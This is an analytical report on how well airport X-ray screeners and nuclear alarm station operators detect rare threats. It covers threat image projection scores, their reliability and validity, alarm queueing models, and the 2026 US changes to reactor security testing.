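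Buser ran a four-month field study in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Twenty-two screeners could inspect bags for up to 60 minutes at a time and stop whenever they felt tired, while a control group of 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. The analysis covered 1,170 sessions by the first group, with about 250,000 images and more than 6,000 artificial threats.

| | Effect of a longer session |
|---|---|
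| Hit rate on artificial threats | Fell only when screeners had many images per minute |
| Share of all bags rejected | Fell slightly at every workload, most when it was high |
| Time per image | Fell slightly at every workload |

Screeners who reject fewer bags, decide faster and, under pressure, find fewer threats behave as if their criterion is rising, meaning that they need more evidence before they reject a bag. Buser explains this pattern with Rubinstein's theory that people deliberately switch to a less demanding way of responding to save effort. On this account, artificial threats in about 2 percent of images did not stop the criterion from rising during a session. However, the share of bags rejected is only a rough substitute for a false alarm rate.

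The study may understate the decline. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes, so the data for the last 20 minutes of the hour come from people who still felt able to continue. A session contained only about five artificial threats on average, too few to judge one person's performance on a single day. Differences between screeners accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in hits, while time, workload and the other measured conditions together accounted for less than 2 percent, so for an airport, who is at the machine probably matters more than how long they have been there.

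Over the four months, hit rate, share of bags rejected and time per image all increased instead, as if screeners had become more careful. They may have done so because they were taking part in a study, or because passengers' luggage changed with the season in ways the analysis didn't capture.

Buser's hour-long laboratory test, described above, also found no decline in the hit rate. Breaks every 20 minutes made no difference to detection, although screeners without breaks reported more distress. The lowest prevalence in that test was 12.5 percent, several times that of any airport's TIP programme, so the test provides little evidence about how people perform when threats are rare.

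CASRA states that TIP keeps screeners' motivation and attention high. None of these studies tested that claim, because every screener in both field studies was using TIP. The studies show how much detection declines with TIP, but the decline without it could be larger, smaller or the same. CASRA also has an interest in the answer. Its chairman in 2018, Adrian Schwaninger, co-wrote much of the research on TIP, including the work on image realism and the four-month field study. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, several of which are unfavorable to TIP, but a trial by people with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence.

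### What a proper trial would need

The direct test is to compare the same airport with and without TIP. The airport would have to measure detection with covert tests, because there is no TIP hit rate when the software is off. In these tests, testers try to get real prohibited items past security unannounced. The airport would also have to record why each bag was rejected, to tell better detection from a greater willingness to reject bags.

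Switching TIP on for some lanes and off for others would be the easiest design to run but probably the worst, because screeners move between lanes and Wolfe's experiments suggest that they would take their expectations with them. It would be better to assign whole groups of screeners at random to work with or without TIP, or to alternate periods of several weeks with and without it and ignore the first days after each change. Screeners would soon notice that the messages had stopped, but the testers could work without knowing whether TIP was on.

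The trial would also be large. Suppose screeners catch 75 percent of test items without TIP and 80 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the airport would need about 2,180 covert tests, half in each condition. The European airport with 728 screeners supplied 1,194 covert tests for analysis from four years of records. At that rate, the trial would take more than seven years. If TIP raised detection from 70 to 80 percent, about 580 tests in total would be enough, which would take roughly two years.

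Where TIP is compulsory, an airport can't turn it off. It could compare insertion rates of 1 and 4 percent, but the difference in detection would probably be smaller, so measuring it would take even more tests. A simulator is more practical. Professional screeners could inspect stored images of whole bags, some with announced artificial threats and a very few with threats that the system scores but never reveals. This would repeat the two-hour experiment with the 82 students, using real screeners and realistic bags.

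Any authority that has compared TIP with no TIP in the field might have kept the results secret, since they would show how often real weapons get through. Nuclear sites that have never injected artificial alarms are better placed to find out whether injection helps, because they can measure how their operators respond to tests before and after they introduce it.

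## Do the scores show how well someone would catch a real threat?

A screener who finds 82 of 100 artificial threats in half a year gets a score of 82 percent. Part of that score may be luck, because the software picks each threat, bag and position at random. The images may also have been easier to spot than a real bomb in a packed suitcase. The first problem concerns reliability, which psychologists define as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. The second concerns validity, the degree to which a score predicts performance on real threats.

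A score can be reliable without being valid. A screener who has memorised the image library will score well every half-year, but the airport will learn little about how well that person would detect a bomb that isn't in the library.

### Separating skill from luck

Classical test theory, the usual model behind exams and questionnaires, assumes that each person has a true score T and that the observed score X is T plus an error. The errors average zero and have nothing to do with T. The variance of the observed scores is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and

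reliability = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(e))

With a reliability of 0.8, real differences between people account for 80 percent of the variance in their scores. Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers look at consistency instead. They split each person's responses into two halves, score both and correlate the halves across people. That correlation applies to a test half as long as the real one, and longer tests are more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown each published in 1910, converts the reliability of one test, r₁, into that of a test k times as long, r₂:

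r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Buser and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.43 for 50 TIP images at the European airport they studied. Solving the formula for k shows how many images a reliability of 0.7 would take:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂)) = (0.7 × 0.57) / (0.43 × 0.3) = 3.09

To reach a reliability of 0.7, the airport would need 3.09 × 50, or about 155 images per screener. For 0.9, the multiplier k is 11.9 and the number rises to about 600. The number rises steeply at high reliabilities because it is proportional to r/(1 − r), where r is the reliability. This ratio is 2.3 at 0.7, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9.

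Handbooks of psychological testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 when a score serves as a first indication or to compare groups. For decisions about one person, they recommend at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. The stricter standard should apply to TIP, because screeners can be required to retrain based on their scores.

A hypothetical airport retrains every screener who scores below 75 percent. In the long run, one of its screeners would find 80 percent of the test images and another would find 70 percent. If each image is an independent draw, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the airport retrains the first screener or fails to retrain the second.

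| Images in the half-year | Chance that the 80 percent screener has to retrain | Chance that the 70 percent screener passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 22% |
| 100 | 9% | 16% |
| 345 | 1% | 2% |

With 50 images, about one decision in five would be wrong for either of them. With 345, the average number per screener at the European airport, mistakes would be rare, at least for two people whose abilities are this far apart.

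### Four years of scores at one airport

A formula made for written tests might not have worked for TIP, because every image is different, some screeners see many more than others, and a person's skill can change in the six months it takes to collect a score. Buser and colleagues therefore checked it against the 1,199,838 responses from 728 screeners. They sorted each person's responses by time, paired neighbouring ones, drew pairs at random and split each pair between two halves. They then correlated the hit rates of the halves across all screeners, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times to average out chance differences between splits.

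For this check, they used screeners with at least 100 images in a six-month period and correlated scores on halves of 5 to 50 images. The formula used the correlation for halves of 25 to predict the correlations for the other sizes, and it did so well in all eight periods. They could then calculate how many images a screener needed in each period.

| Half-year | Images for 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 | Screeners with too few images for 0.8 |
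|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| 2 | 98 | 167 | 376 | 23% |
| 3 | 113 | 193 | 433 | 23% |
| 4 | 123 | 211 | 475 | 27% |
| 5 | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| 6 | 131 | 224 | 503 | 29% |
| 7 | 142 | 243 | 547 | 46% |
| 8 | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

The paper's main conclusion, that about 100 images are enough, applies to a reliability of 0.7 in the early periods, and 0.7 is too low for decisions about individuals. A reliability of 0.8 required 214 images on average over the four years, and 0.9 required 481. In the last half-year, 0.9 required 728 images, and no screener had seen that many. The larger numbers are also extrapolations. To keep part-time staff in the analysis, Buser and colleagues based the table on halves of only ten images, and they had tested the formula only up to 100 images in total.

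Reliability fell over the four years because the screeners' scores rose. The mean hit rate was below 90 percent in the first five half-years, and as it climbed further, more screeners scored near the maximum. Each individual score became more precise. With 100 images, a screener whose true hit rate is 80 percent has a standard error of 4 percentage points, while one at 95 percent has a standard error of about 2. But the differences between screeners shrank even faster than the errors, so the scores became less useful for telling them apart. This is a problem for an airport that ranks its staff, but not for one that only checks whether they meet a fixed standard.

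Before 2025, only one study, by Hofer and Schwaninger, had examined the reliability of TIP scores. They correlated screeners' hit rates on even days with their rates on odd days, and their rates in one period with their rates in the next. Reliability differed sharply between cabin and checked baggage.

| | Cabin baggage (333 screeners) | Checked baggage (74 screeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd days, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
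| Even and odd days, all data | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |
| One period and the next | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.60 (one month each) to 0.75 (eight months each) |

The researchers concluded that the cabin baggage scores were too unreliable for judging individuals. They suspected that the standard library was too easy, since nearly everyone seemed to have mastered it within weeks, and that threats merged into images of passengers' bags varied too much in difficulty. In checked baggage, each image always showed the bomb in the same bag and the same place, so it was equally difficult for everyone.

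Hofer and Schwaninger probably judged the cabin baggage scores a little too harshly. They didn't correct for having split the data in half. When corrected to apply to the full data, the highest cabin correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.73, although the seven-month correlation rises only from 0.33 to 0.50. They also didn't count how many images each person had seen. Buser and colleagues' larger and probably harder data set shows that threats merged into passengers' bags can give reliable scores if each person sees enough of them.

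The excellent figures for checked baggage are also somewhat suspect, because the library contained 64 bombs and the same images could turn up in both halves of a person's data. A screener who remembered an image would find it on both even and odd days, which would raise the correlation even if they could not recognise a new bomb.

### Do high scorers find more smuggled items?

Covert tests measure how screeners deal with real objects, so researchers can use them to check validity. Buser and colleagues used the airport's covert tests in which the prohibited item was in the baggage and not on the tester's body. For each test, they took the same screener's hit rate on all artificial threats in the six months before and after, about 1,072 images on average.

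The paper gives the size of this sample inconsistently, as 1,184 or 1,194 tests and 468 or 474 screeners. Only 1,184 and 468 fit its average of 2.53 tests per person. It also gives two odds ratios for the main result, 1.481 in the text and 1.463 in the results table. The table's value is better to use because it matches the coefficient printed beside it.

An odds ratio of 1.463 means that a screener whose TIP hit rate is one standard deviation higher has 46 percent higher odds of finding the item. The mean hit rate in the covert tests was 0.79, so a screener one standard deviation above the TIP average would find roughly 85 of 100 smuggled items, and a screener one standard deviation below it would find about 72. The standard error gives a range of about 1.25 to 1.7 for the odds ratio, so the link is real but modest.

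The difficulty of the test had a much larger effect. The odds of success were about one-eighth as high in the hardest tests as in the easiest, regardless of the screener. Hindsight may explain some of this difference, because the airport's quality control team rated the difficulty again after the test, when it knew whether the screener had found the item.

Two features of the analysis weaken the claim that TIP scores *predict* covert test results. The TIP scores include months after each test, when the screener had discussed the result with the testers and might have become more careful. Both measures are also hit rates, so a screener who rejects many bags will do well on both without being better at telling threats from harmless items.

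American data are less encouraging. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) found that TSA officers who did well on a 72-image tablet test were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. They also compared TIP scores with covert test results. According to Buser and colleagues, the correlation was 0.31 in one data set and absent in a second, and Mitroff and colleagues considered the validity of TIP unclear.

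These results conflict less than they seem to. Covert tests are rare, so each person's covert test score is very noisy, and noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Two scores can normally correlate at no more than √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. The reliability of 0.43 for 50 TIP images implies a reliability of 0.5 for 66 images. If one covert test is about as informative about a person as one TIP image, ten covert tests have a reliability of 10/(10 + 66), or 0.13. Even a TIP score with a reliability of 0.9 that measured exactly the same ability could then correlate with them at no more than √(0.9 × 0.13) = 0.34. On these assumptions, a correlation of 0.31 would be close to the maximum, and a small data set could easily show none. Whether this explains Mitroff's null result depends on how many covert tests each officer had.

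Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that screeners with better TIP scores do better in a certification test of threat detection. This offers only some indirect support, because both tests use images. Evidence that these screeners also find more real threats in real bags would be stronger.

### Images that look wrong

If screeners find artificial threats because they look artificial, their scores measure the wrong skill. In 2022 Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about what gave test images away, then had 51 others rate 600 images from one airport. The raters judged that the software had positioned the threat badly in 24 percent of the images. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. They also judged the scenario unrealistic in 26 percent of the images,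 such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Altogether, 34 percent of the images had at least one of these problems.

Raters judged 8 percent of the images unrealistic when the software had put the threat in a bag, suitcase or backpack, and 65 percent when it had put the threat among loose items in a tray. They rarely reported faults in colour, sharpness or size. They may have missed some faults, however, because few screeners have seen enough real bombs on an X-ray screen to know exactly how one should look.

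A visible fault in an image doesn't necessarily help screeners find the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images, with and without their threats, to 83 other screeners in a simulated screening task. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not, perhaps because screeners notice this fault only after spotting the threat.

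The odd angles raised the scores very little. According to the fitted model, an image with this fault would be missed 6.5 percentage points more often if the fault were removed. About one image in six had the fault, so removing it from the whole library would raise the airport's overall miss rate by about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The model rests on correlations between the raters' judgements and the miss rates, and no one edited the images to check it. It also measures how the fault affected people who were simply looking for threats. Screeners at work have more reason to learn the signs, because their jobs can depend on their scores.

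Easy bags inflated the scores much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images with nearly empty or simple contents, the detection rate dropped by about 10 percentage points. If the software picks bags at random, it puts many artificial threats in bags with little to hide them, which an attacker would presumably avoid. Using fewer simple bags would also make the images more realistic, because positioning faults occurred in only 6 percent of the images of at least medium complexity. The researchers suggest that the software should measure how complex a bag is and insert fewer threats into simple ones. It should still insert some, or screeners would learn that simple bags never contain artificial threats.

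### Hard images, familiar images and missing false alarms

Even perfectly realistic images vary in difficulty. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (2008), Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues analysed 16,329 TIP responses by about 700 screeners at a large European airport. The hit rate depended most on the threat itself and its angle in the X-ray, then on how much other objects covered it. The bag's darkness had a slight effect, and its size and clutter had no significant effect. In a controlled test with 200 screeners at five sites, these image factors together had a multiple correlation of 0.77 with sensitivity. Hours of computer training correlated with sensitivity at 0.63, which is reassuring because practice should improve scores on a test of skill.

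Chance differences in difficulty even out as a screener sees more images, and the reliability figures already allow for them, but systematic differences persist. Suppose one screener usually checks families' crammed bags and a colleague usually checks business travellers' lightly packed ones. The first will score lower in every half-year and in both halves of the data. The split-half correlation would treat this as a consistent difference between the two screeners, although it comes from the bags they see. Schwaninger and colleagues also suspected that the software abandoned insertions more often in small bags, which would make the scored bags an unrepresentative sample.

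An airport could correct for much of this with data it already has. Threat images in the 2022 study averaged 376 recorded responses each in a year, enough to estimate how often screeners miss each one. If two screeners each find 80 percent of their images, but colleagues find the first screener's images 85 percent of the time and the second's 75 percent, the first is 5 points below expectation and the second is 5 points above. This comparison adjusts for the threat and its angle. Adjusting for the bag as well would need the kind of complexity measure that Riz à Porta and colleagues propose.

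The effect of familiarity with the images is harder to remove. The hit rate at the European airport rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to greater skill and how much to screeners recognising the images. They recommend that airports replace the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. This makes differences between screeners visible again, but the average will drop even if nobody has become worse, so it can't be compared directly with earlier averages. Comparing hit rates on new images and old ones of similar difficulty would help to separate the two explanations. If screeners do well only on the old images, they have learned to recognise them.

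Cabin scores also lack a false alarm rate, so they can't separate sensitivity from a readiness to reject bags. In *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* (2004), Hofer and Schwaninger tested 62 people on X-ray images of bags, half of them with homemade bombs, before and after computer training. The correlation between a person's hit rate and sensitivity (d') was between 0.74 and 0.78, so the hit rate accounted for only 55 to 61 percent of the variation in sensitivity. Ranking people by hits would put quite a few of them in the wrong place.

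The same experiment gave another reason to be careful with d'. When Hofer and Schwaninger plotted hits against false alarms at each level of confidence, two straight lines fitted the points better than the smooth curve that signal detection theory predicts. They recommended reporting a second measure, A', which makes no explicit assumption about how the evidence is distributed. With a hit rate H and a lower false alarm rate F,

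A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

An A' of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A screener with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms scores 0.91, and so does one with 90 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms. Among other flaws, A' tends to underestimate ability when people are strongly biased towards one answer, but either measure would be fairer than the hit rate alone.

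### Which decisions the scores can support

Comparing groups is the safest use of the scores. Chance variation averages out over thousands of responses, and a bias such as overly easy images affects both groups about equally. CASRA (2024) describes a comparison of screeners working beside the lane with screeners in a remote room, based on 669,168 TIP decisions by 1,706 people over two years. CASRA (2025) describes a study of night shifts based on nearly four million responses from 1,437 screeners. With this much data, sampling error is very small, and the main concern is other differences between the groups. If passengers carry different luggage at night, for example, the luggage could change the scores, and collecting more responses would not remove that effect.

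Tracking one airport's scores over time works on the same principle, but only while the image library and the machines stay the same. An airport that changes its images should keep some of the old ones in use for a while so that it can compare results on the same images before and after the change.

Judging individuals requires more care, because a reliable score for one person takes many images. At the European airport's insertion rate of 2.9 percent, a screener has to inspect about 7,400 bags to see the 214 images that gave a reliability of 0.8 on average. Full-time staff at a busy airport can do that in half a year, but part-time staff may not, nor may staff at small checkpoints, such as those at nuclear power plants, which Schwaninger and colleagues list among the places that use TIP equipment. Their sites could collect data for longer or insert more threats. Until there is enough data,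 a low score should lead to a standardised test rather than directly to a penalty. Managers should also check what share of bags a person rejects before praising a high score.

TIP scores don't give the probability of catching a real threat. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' hit rate was higher on TIP images than in covert tests, and they warn that someone with a TIP score of 90 percent shouldn't be expected to find 90 percent of real threats. An airport could estimate the gap as they did, by fitting its own TIP scores to its covert test results. The estimate would still cover only the reading of X-ray images, because TIP doesn't test the hand search that has to follow a correct alarm. The 79 percent hit rate in the study's covert tests also applies only to items that the airport's own quality control team chose and packed, and an attacker who has studied the checkpoint may choose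 something harder to detect.

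## How well do alarm station operators perform, and how are they tested now?

Airports have a score for every screener, though the scores need careful interpretation. Much less is public about how alarm station operators perform. In *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016) reported that little data existed on how well operators can spot a target on a video monitor, so they had to assume values for their calculations. Most of the public evidence comes from Sandia and consists of interviews with two former operators, two small experiments on people who weren't operators, and a mathematical model.

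### What the operator has to decide

Sandia's researchers began with a goal-directed task analysis to work out what the job involves. In this method, an analyst reads the written procedures, interviews people who have done the work, and lists their goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. Speed, Woo and colleagues identified 10 sub-goals, 12 critical decisions and 63 pieces of information in *Human Factors in Security*. Speed later reported 85 pieces of information, probably because the list was still growing.

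Operators find the cause of each alarm, call the response force, decide who needs to know what, and check that messages are getting through. They also warn the response force of hazards and guide it until a commander in the field takes over. Much of an operator's work begins after an alarm turns out to be real, whereas a screener's responsibility for a suspicious bag largely ends once a colleague starts the hand search.

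Operators can fail in several ways. They may miss an alarm, or notice it but assume it is a nuisance alarm like all the others. They may also recognise an attack but misjudge how fast it is moving and send the response force to the wrong place. A test in which operators only classify alarms as threat or nuisance would not detect that last kind of error.

To tell a threat from a nuisance, operators often have to consider more than one alarm. Both former operators wanted to know exactly where an alarm was and what kind of sensor had raised it, but Speed and colleagues concluded that they really needed to know whether the recent alarms formed a path towards something valuable. A map that also shows how long ago each alarm occurred comes closer to showing this than one that marks only the alarms' locations.

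The analysis depends heavily on whom Speed interviewed. When she asked the two former operators to choose the 15 most important pieces of information, only six appeared on both lists. One of the two had worked mostly at sites where operators couldn't assess alarms by camera. More interviews might well have produced a different list, but they probably wouldn't have made the job look simpler.

According to Speed and colleagues, evaluations of security systems often end at the console that displays the information. The standard calculation does include the operator, as Bandlow and colleagues show:

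probability of detection = probability that the sensor responds × probability that the operator judges the alarm correctly

If a sensor responds to 90 percent of intrusions and the operator is right 60 percent of the time, the system detects 54 percent of intrusions, not the 90 percent an analyst would calculate by assuming a perfect operator. The formula is sound, but it requires a figure for the operator's accuracy. Speed, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Method for Determining the Sensitivity of a Physical Security System*, propose extending d', the measure of sensitivity used for individual observers, to the whole system of people and equipment. That would include operators in the overall result, but it would still require data on their performance.

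### Searching for a T, and watching a simulated fence

Speed, Woo and colleagues then tried to measure how the rarity of targets affects detection (*Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, 2018). They gave 58 people 1,000 displays each in a session that took over two hours. The participants looked for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts, and each display disappeared after seven seconds. Depending on the group, 500, 100, 10 or one of the displays contained a target, and the last display always did. The participants were student interns, according to the earlier paper by Speed and colleagues, not alarm station operators.

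In the group whose only target came last, 1 of 14 people found it. In the group with a target in one display out of ten, nobody found the final target, although they had already seen 99 targets and should have done better than people who had seen none. The researchers could not explain this result.

Chance may partly explain the results for the final display. Each person had only one chance to find the target in that display, and each group had only 14 or 15 people. If everyone in the one-in-ten group had a 10 percent chance of finding the last target, the whole group would miss it about one time in five. In the preliminary results, 5 of 14 people (36 percent) in the most successful group found the final target, compared with 1 of 13 in the single-target group at that stage. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. The final display alone therefore can't show how much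 rarity matters.

The full set of displays is more informative. Even when half the displays contained a target, participants found only about half of the targets. They also made few false alarms, so Speed and colleagues inferred a strong bias towards answering "no target". Rarity can't explain the bias in this group, because targets were common. The measured bias may partly reflect how hard the search was, since someone who hasn't found the T before time runs out will naturally say that there isn't one.

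An alarm station differs from this task in ways that could help or hurt detection. The alarm directs the operator to one zone, where an intruder may be moving and easier to see than a small T. But a site with 100 alarms a day takes ten days to produce 1,000, and its operators may wait decades for a real intrusion.

The next experiment was much closer to an operator's job. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, simulated a site with an alarmed perimeter and showed participants 1,000 alarms, of which 500, 100, 10 or one were again attacks. Birds, other animals and weather caused the rest. For each alarm, participants had video from the five seconds before and after it, a live view, and a map showing the alarmed sector and the direction of the camera. They had to classify each alarm as a nuisance or an attack.

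Speed and colleagues wanted security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. Twelve people took part, or about three per group if the groups were equal. The researchers judged the videos too easy, although independent raters had scored the attacks for difficulty beforehand. The researchers still saw the pattern they expected, especially in response bias, but the groups were too small to confirm it. The experiment mainly produced a simulator that could test real operators with harder videos.

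Neither experiment gives a hit rate for alarm station operators. Together with the studies of airport screeners, they make it likely that rarity affects operators too, but they don't show by how much.

### What happens when alarms form a queue

An operator who judges every alarm correctly can still be too late. The usual calculations assume that somebody starts assessing the intruder's alarm the moment it sounds. Bandlow and colleagues replaced that assumption with a queue, in which alarms arrive at random and operators handle them in order. For a single operator, the average wait before anyone looks at an alarm is

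wait = ½(C² + 1) × ρS / (1 − ρ)

S is the time the operator needs per alarm, and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, which equals the alarm rate multiplied by S. C is the standard deviation of S divided by its mean, a measure of how much the handling time varies. Bandlow and colleagues assumed 45 seconds to assess an alarm and one second to switch from another task, which gives an S of 46 seconds, and a C of 0.1. At 40 alarms an hour, the operator is busy 51 percent of the time, and the average wait is 0.505 × 0.51 × 46 / 0.49, or about 24 seconds.

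The model also assumes that operators respond more slowly once frequent harmless alarms have eroded their trust in the system. For one operator, it adds a hesitation of 10 seconds per alarm when the rate exceeds 40 alarms an hour, and 20 seconds when it exceeds 80. The table applies the formula with and without the 10-second hesitation.

| Alarms per hour | Average wait at 46 seconds per alarm | Average wait with 10 seconds of hesitation |
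|---|---|---|
| 4 (about 100 a day) | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 40 | 24 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 60 | 76 seconds | 6.6 minutes |
| 70 | 3.3 minutes | The queue never clears |

The wait rises sharply as the operator runs out of spare time, so a small hesitation can lengthen it a great deal. For comparison, the model's response force needs 70 seconds to reach the intruder. In the example, a single operator eventually fell so far behind that the calculated chance of stopping an intruder dropped to zero. Two operators also struggled at high alarm rates. With three or more, the hesitation made no difference.

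These results illustrate the mechanism and don't describe any real site. The delays caused by distrust are assumptions, because the published studies of distrust used tasks unlike the operator's. The zero is too pessimistic, since the model handles alarms strictly in order, while a real operator could jump to the one that looks most serious. But the model is probably too optimistic in treating alarms as independent, because a storm can set off many sensors within minutes. A site that averages four alarms an hour has almost no queue on a calm night but may have a long one in high wind.

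Bandlow and colleagues also compared two site designs against a target of at least an 80 percent chance of interrupting an intruder. If operators always judged alarms correctly, the much cheaper design, with fewer sensors and two operators, met the target. If they were right only 60 percent of the time, that design never reached it, and the site would need the design with more sensors and four operators, which would cost $105 million over ten years. Owners sometimes spend millions to delay an intruder by a few more seconds, so measuring their operators' performance first seems a reasonable investment.

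### The dispute over clearing every alarm

The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, requires at least two continuously staffed alarm stations at each power reactor site. The plant must assess every alarm, start a response to it, and record its cause and outcome. Operators in both stations must know how every alarm was resolved.

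According to Speed and colleagues, supporters of making operators clear every alarm say that it makes someone answerable for each one and keeps operators alert when real intrusions hardly ever happen. Speed and colleagues argue that it may instead reduce detection as harmless alarms multiply, because people who classify harmless alarms all day learn to label alarms as harmless automatically.

The letter-search experiment supports only part of that argument. Its participants had to judge all 1,000 displays and still missed many targets, so having to respond doesn't by itself make people search well. But no group responded to fewer displays, so the experiment can't show that clearing fewer alarms would help. These studies also don't test the claim that clearing alarms keeps people alert.

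Removing harmless alarms would also leave real alarms very rare. Suppose the hypothetical site with 36,500 harmless alarms a year has one intrusion in ten years. About one alarm in 365,000 is then real. A filter that removes 95 percent of the harmless alarms and keeps the real one raises this to about one in 18,000, still far rarer than the single target in 1,000 displays. Speed and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, operators who see only alarms from actual attacks may never see an alarm.

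The stronger objection to clearing every alarm is that operators may be unable to keep up during an attack. Speed's team asked the lead developer of an alarm display to play the operator while a colleague triggered a sensor about every five seconds. He had to acknowledge each alarm and enter its type and cause through a series of menus, and he was soon overwhelmed. At the 45 seconds per alarm assumed in the queueing model, nine operators would have to work without pause to keep up. This was an informal trial with one person, but he knew the software better than any operator would.

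Speed proposed a compromise for such moments. One operator would look at each alarm and press either "keep" or "defer". Kept alarms would go to a second operator, who would work out what was happening across the site. Deferred alarms would wait until somebody had time to record their causes. Speed had not yet checked the idea against the customer's requirements. The compromise also would not remove the effect of rarity, since an operator who has seen thousands of harmless alarms may press "defer" as automatically as "nuisance".

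The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. On a quiet night with four alarms an hour, operators have plenty of time to clear each one, and the record is valuable. In a storm or an attack, paperwork takes time they need for deciding about the alarms. A rule could require operators to look at every alarm immediately but let them do the paperwork later.

### What the present tests reveal

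Most of the tests that the federal rule requires at power reactors are of equipment. Plants must check at least every seven days that each intrusion alarm works, and must test how well the detection equipment performs, following their own security plans. Staff check on-site communications at the start of every shift. The rule requires plants to train and qualify their operators, but sets no minimum share of intrusions that an operator must recognise. The commission can ask a plant to demonstrate that its armed and unarmed staff can do their jobs, which would include operators.

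| Type of test | What it measures | What it reveals about an operator on an ordinary shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly alarm check | Whether the sensor's signal arrives | Very little if the operator knows about the check |
| Performance test of a sensor | How reliably the sensor detects a tester | One decision per test, but only if nobody warns the operator |
| Force-on-force exercise, a mock attack | How the site detects, directs and stops an attack | How the operator copes with an attack that everyone expects |
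| Simulator | Judgement on many events whose cause is known | Skill, but not attention during a long and uneventful watch |

The weekly checks already send artificial events through the alarm system, and a site with 50 sensors would run at least 2,600 a year. But operators often know about them. Speed's list of information that operators use to explain an alarm includes scheduled tests and advance notice of the alarm, and one of the former operators ranked an indication that the alarm was unplanned as the most important item. Operators need this information to avoid sending armed guards after a technician, but when they have it, the check can't show whether they would have recognised a stranger.

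Unannounced tests with a real person would show how well operators perform, but they produce little data. Suppose a site has 20 operators and sends a tester to the perimeter once a week. Each operator faces two or three tests a year. An operator who recognises 90 percent of intruders has a 73 percent chance of a perfect record over three tests, and one who recognises only 70 percent still has a 34 percent chance. It would take many years to tell them apart. The tests could give a useful measure of the operators as a group much sooner.

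Force-on-force exercises give the most complete picture of a response, including the operator's later duties, which few other tests cover. They are less useful for measuring detection. A mock attack involving armed guards needs preparation and safety measures, so the people on shift almost certainly know something is coming, and an attack that day is no longer a rare event. The rule also describes the plant's own programme of drills and exercises as a way to assess armed responders and armed security officers, and doesn't name alarm station operators. Operators' mistakes may come up in an exercise, but the programme isn't designed to score them.

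Under the commission's criteria for security staff, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, central alarm station operators must pass a physical examination and have no physical weakness that would harm their work. An examination can rule out poor eyesight, but it can't show whether an operator will still check each alarm properly after many caused by animals such as foxes.

The alarm log is the largest record of operators' work and the easiest to misread. It gives a cause for each alarm, but most of these causes are the operator's own judgement, so an operator who mistakes an intruder for a deer will log a deer. A supervisor could catch the mistake by reviewing the stored video. Checking a random sample of dismissed alarms would be a way to estimate, with little effort, how often operators classify harmless alarms carelessly, but the sample would rarely include a missed intruder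 because there are so few of them.

### Fewer exercises under the new US plans

The United States is now reducing some of this testing. On 3 April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved changes that would maintain the goals of its security inspections with about half the resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The commission has run force-on-force inspections since 1991. By 2028, plants will lead these drills instead of the commission, and its inspectors will observe, according to Nuclear News's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commission keeps the power to review and approve the scenarios.

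The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would go further and cut plants' tactical response drills from four a year to two. Each shift member would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The commission argues that plants' mature training programmes have consistently kept their security forces competent, and that full exercises use the most resources. The public could comment until 27 July 2026.

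The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), says the plan would make plants more vulnerable to attack. Losing exercises may matter less for alarm station operators than it seems, because exercises provide little information about ordinary shifts. But if the three-year interval applies to them, many operators will go much longer without handling even a simulated attack, and they have few other chances to practise directing a response.

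The same proposal would drop the compulsory written exams and the 40-hour minimum for on-the-job training, and let plants evaluate people by their performance instead. A plant could then score its operators on artificial alarms, but the changes would not require it to, and a plant that wanted mainly to save money could test less.

### Where filters stand

In Sandia's published work, software that judges alarms before or alongside the operator has so far appeared only as designs and trials. The patent *Central alarm station interface for situation awareness* (Speed, 2021) describes a method that looks for patterns in where and when alarms occur and marks the alarms as genuine if it finds one. This automates the judgment that the former operators were trying to make from the map. The patent gives no evidence that any site uses the method.

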